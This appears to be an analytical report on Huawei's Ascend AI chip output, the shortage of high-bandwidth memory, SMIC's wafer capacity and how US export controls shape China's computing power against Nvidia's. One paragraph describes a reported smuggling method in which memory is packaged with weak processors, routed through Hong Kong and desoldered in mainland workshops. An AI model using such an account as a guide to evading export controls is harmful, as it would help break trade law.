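BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Chinese companies had expected the rule for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies acquired 13 million HBM stacks in total, and that Samsung sold 11.4 million of them directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on.

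At eight stacks each, 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates what remained at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the packages failed, this used up about 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

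Smuggling has added to the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes one method that The Information reported. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but when it is packaged with a processor, whether it can be exported depends on the processor. Smugglers therefore have Samsung and SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak for data centres, and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp along the way. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no figure for how much memory arrives this way.

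### How many Ascend chips did Huawei make in 2024 and 2025?

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 figure was partly a forecast because they published it in September. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, but the two estimates may not be independent because Epoch AI takes several of its model's inputs from SemiAnalysis.

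Other figures are lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 400,000. Particle.news cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei wanted to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure.

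Kessler did not explain his figure of 200,000. He may have meant only chips with dies from SMIC, which would remove much of the disagreement. The figure is hard to believe as a limit on all Ascend chips. Even the lower CSIS estimate of 2 million TSMC dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging losses, and Huawei had the memory for them. A total near 800,000 is therefore plausible, but the split between 910Bs and 910Cs is less certain.

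### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 910C total is higher than the 280,000 above because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which left enough memory for another 150,000 chips.

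The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own kind of HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, because it moves only 1.6 terabytes per second and, in a purported photograph, seems to sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes per second. Huawei recommends the 950PR for the first stage of running a language model, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. To write the answer, the chip must reread the model's data for roughly every new word, so slow memory leaves the processor idle.

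This choice of memory is the main reason an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast looks too low. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative but considered it unsuitable for leading language models. In Epoch AI's estimate, half of the year's chips use this slower memory, and another third use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted.

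The 1.5 million figure relies partly on planned shipments rather than counts of finished chips. It includes 750,000 950PRs from a shipment plan reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million in support, but that is also the number Huawei expects to ship. A Bloomberg report carried by Particle.news said Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips.

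Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. Epoch divided the unusual revenue of two distributors suspected of smuggling by a memory price of $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan says a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is more than $110 per gigabyte. Distributors may charge much less than street dealers, but if their price was anywhere near that, the same revenue would mean far less memory, and so far fewer chips.

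### Does Huawei run out of wafers or memory first?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both think HBM is the main limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary for DIGITIMES, point to SMIC's wafers. The answer depends partly on how many advanced wafers China can process, and estimates of that vary widely:

- SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to the CSIS report.
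- Patel and colleagues' "conservative" estimate for SMIC is 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
- The whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 in early 2026, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The government wants 100,000 within one to two years.

With the yields from the illustration above and a packaging yield of 80%, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would take roughly 130,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month, if SMIC made all the dies. That is about a fifth of SMIC's capacity by Patel and colleagues' figures, but more than half of the national total by Nikkei's. Huawei's phones also need about 2,600 wafers a month for every 10 million phone chips. If Nikkei's figure is right, SMIC would have little capacity left for other customers.

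Huawei competes for these wafers with other designers, including Cambricon, an SMIC customer whose chips are popular with ByteDance and other Chinese companies. For a small designer with less influence than Huawei, getting wafers may well be the harder problem. Huawei can turn extra wafers into 950PRs without any HBM, so a larger share of SMIC's capacity would let Huawei make more chips even during a memory shortage.

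New factories may ease the pressure on SMIC. The Hua Hong group can now make 7 nm-class chips and should be producing several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which cites Reuters. The AI chip designer Biren plans to use the production line, which Huawei reportedly helped set up.

Huawei may also have factories of its own. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and that its factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) notes that Huawei denies running a network of at least 11 factories behind state-owned companies. Nikkei describes one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production. There are no public output figures for these factories,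 and they have probably contributed little to the Ascend totals so far.

Memory seems to limit Huawei's output more than logic dies do. When Beijing asked Washington to relax export controls during the 2025 trade talks, it asked about high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and not about lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it were mainly short of logic dies. It now expects the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*), so it will need this memory soon.

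CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that limited production would start within two months. Only 20% to 30% of the chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have risen.

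Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. Those chips would need roughly 1.2 million stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei does not name the supplier of the HBM it ships. Without the 950DTs, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall to about 1.2 million chips.

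Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on CXMT. It plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). It is also reportedly working with the memory maker SwaySure and the government on a new memory factory in Shenzhen (Li, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, 2026). More data pins would let each stack move data faster, but Huawei would still need a factory that can make the stacks in large numbers with few defects.

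## How close can China come to the computing power that Nvidia gets from TSMC?

Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Even in an optimistic case, it would make at most 18% as much in 2030 as Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Huawei says it now outsells Nvidia in China, which is possible despite its lower output because Washington and Beijing have between them kept most of Nvidia's chips out of the country. Whether China can supply its own companies is therefore a separate question from whether it can match American output.

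### Chips times speed

Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Epoch AI measures performance in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip. The per-chip figures below are calculated from the chips' published speeds and from the totals.

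| 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | 0.5 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.6 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is nearly seven times as fast, so it produces about 26 times as much total computing power. Using the values in Epoch AI's ranges that most favour Huawei, Huawei's share reaches 6%.

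### What Chinese memory alone would support

Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign HBM or slower memory. To estimate what Huawei could keep up without either, Epoch AI counts only chips with HBM from CXMT and XMC:

1. CXMT processes 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are SemiAnalysis's forecasts.
2. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon and others compete for it. It also gets everything XMC makes, which is a tenth of CXMT's output.
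3. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.
4. Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.
5. Each company's memory supply, multiplied by the computing it pairs with each gigabyte, gives its total.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

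By 2028 Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly a hundred million. China's memory shortage eases over the two years to 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei could use more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more logic silicon from SMIC, and the supply of wafers might limit production.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic when a language model is generating its answer. Nvidia leads by a factor of 71 in 2026 and 32 in 2028. Huawei may even match Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar. The two would be equal if a 950DT cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 cost $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

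Epoch AI also considers two cases that are generous to China. In one, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. That would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. In the other, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's 2030 output.

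These forecasts assume that Huawei will stop using slower memory after 2026, and this is the assumption most likely to make them too low. Huawei's 950PR uses slower memory and accounts for about 380,000 H100-equivalents this year, three times what Chinese HBM supports. Epoch AI saw no sign of a successor in Huawei's roadmap, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR. If that chip also uses slower memory, Huawei's output could be well above 1% of Nvidia's.

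The amount of memory in Nvidia's 2028 chip, the Rubin Ultra, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, while reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If the chip has a terabyte and runs at the same speed, Nvidia would get a quarter as much computing power from each gigabyte as it would under Epoch AI's assumption.

### An earlier estimate

McGuire reached much the same conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia's and Huawei's roadmaps implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, but their total computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. In a high scenario with twice as many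 chips, the share falls from 5% to 2%.

McGuire described the high scenario's 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier, and Epoch AI now agrees with it. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million chips, is midway between the two scenarios. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even the high scenario gives Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

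The 950 is about a third less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C, by the measure in the US export rules. McGuire sees this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies. That reading is consistent with TechInsights' discovery of TSMC dies in the 910C and with Huawei's decision to make the 950's dies smaller.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei announced three new series of Ascend chips for the next three years. A year later, after Epoch AI had done its modelling, it moved some of the dates forward. The reference notes *ascend 910* give both versions:

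| Chip | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | Peak 4-bit speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 2 petaflops | 96 or 144 GB |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 4 petaflops | up to 288 GB |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | probably 8 petaflops | – |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 8 petaflops | – |
| 980 | – | 2029 | – | – |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The 960PR's speed is inferred from *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), which reports that it is double what was expected. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) points out that a datasheet is still needed for some of Huawei's numbers.

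The new dates roughly halve the gap per chip in 2027. Epoch AI had forecast that Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops, would be 17.5 times as fast as the 950, at 2 petaflops. Rubin is about 9 times as fast as the 960DT.

Huawei's total computing power changes much less. The 960DT has twice the speed and twice the memory of the larger 950DT, so each gigabyte of HBM supports the same amount of computing in either chip. While HBM is scarce, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs. The 970 is still due in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

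### Large clusters

Large AI models run on many chips at once, so a company can make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. At full size, a SuperPoD has about the same peak 4-bit speed as 17 racks of Nvidia B300s.

Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each had 384 910C chips, that would be about 380,000 chips in total. This is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made 610,000 by the end of 2025.

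China also has an advantage in electricity. McGuire accepts that it equals or surpasses the United States in generating power, so Chinese data centres can more easily use chips that waste power. But cheap power and bigger clusters don't increase the number of chips. McGuire calculates that even in the high scenario Huawei could build only about 600 full SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

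Linking chips also wastes some of their computing power, because they sit idle while they wait for data. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second each at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Huawei advertises that each chip can exchange a terabyte a second with the network in each direction, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

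The design works best when most traffic stays between neighbours, or when messages are small. Mixture-of-experts models are a promising case. They have many specialised parts, and each word passes through only a few. A large cluster can spread the parts over many chips, so each weak chip has less to do. Huawei hasn't published how fast one half of a SuperPoD can send data to the other half, so outsiders can't tell how well it handles heavier traffic.

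Huawei itself says that communication between chips keeps the useful output of very large clusters far below the combined capacity of their chips. It claims that its new interconnect raises the share of peak speed that a model uses from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026). If that holds for customers, they would get 75% more work from the same hardware.

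Huawei's systems have so far been smaller than planned. The SuperPoD Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*). For the Ascend 960, Huawei first planned a system of 15,488 chips and now offers one of up to 4,096. The new system replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger ones, which saves 550 kilowatts and, Huawei says, doubles the time between failures.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's software

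Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a user gets. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip, depending only on the software. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although it has 80% of the peak speed. If every Ascend fell short by that much, Huawei's output would be just under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026, rather than just under 4%.

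Training a model has proved harder than running one. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek also generated most of its models' output on Western hardware.

DeepSeek has since released software that lets developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), so they have less code to rewrite. A September headline on HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) put DeepSeek's purchases at 160,000 Huawei AI chips, about a tenth of this year's estimated production. Neither report shows that DeepSeek has trained a leading model on Huawei chips. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say Chinese developers still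 often rely on American chips for training.

CANN could improve quickly if this continues. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding its weak points, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 also supports the programming model that CUDA uses. But CANN has only 5,270 active developers a month, and about two in five work for Huawei.

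### Can Huawei meet demand in China?

虎嗅网 reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said this autumn that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on Huawei's own data. Xu gave no percentage and did not explain the method. The claim is believable because Nvidia's licensed H200 sales came to less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-2026 that the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls.

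Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon should gain a significantly larger share of China's AI servers. A larger share does little to show whether Chinese companies get enough computing power. Xu also said that Ascend supply falls far short of domestic demand, and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. The price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000, though higher memory prices explain much of the increase. Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad, despite interest from Malaysia.

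Many buyers would still choose Nvidia. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August, but that Chinese chips could not fully replace the H200. Patel and colleagues attribute the apparent lack of interest in Nvidia's weaker H20 to government pressure on the big technology companies. Those companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, and ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American cloud. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts such rentals, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

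### Do the controls hold China back?

McGuire, Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI all think the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's AI chip production, and their evidence is about quantity. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, against the 300,000 they expected. The 5 million figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all of China's advanced wafers go to Huawei's AI chips. The 300,000 forecast has proved too low, but 1.5 million chips is still far below 5 million.

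McGuire opposes selling H200s for the same reason. Selling China 3 million of them in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's estimated output this year.

Against this, Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win buyers and developers. Huang says those competitors have become "giants". Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it has a reason to say this, but the Chinese commentary in 虎嗅网 similarly argues that the controls made AI development harder and also gave Chinese companies a reason to spend time and money on alternatives.

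Much depends on whether Beijing would have let Nvidia keep the Chinese market. Patel and colleagues argue that China wanted its own chips before the export controls and will keep working until it has them, so Nvidia's sales would only help China through the shortage. Later events mostly support this argument. By the time Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing was steering buyers to domestic chips. Nvidia now says it would struggle to offer a competitive product that both governments would approve.

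The controls have probably increased Huawei's share of the supply while shrinking the total. Extra customers bring Huawei money and better software, but the controls restrict what it lacks most, which is memory and advanced wafers.

### If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped

All these forecasts assume that TSMC's factories keep running. Nvidia depends on the ones in Taiwan and SMIC does not, so a war or blockade that closed them would hurt Nvidia far more. Based on the 2026 figures, Nvidia's output would have to fall by about 96% to match Huawei's. Chips already in data centres would keep running, and in September 2025 the United States controlled more than 70% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Patel and colleagues. They also believe that TSMC still makes Huawei's server processors and the switches in its clusters, in which case Huawei would lose supplies too.
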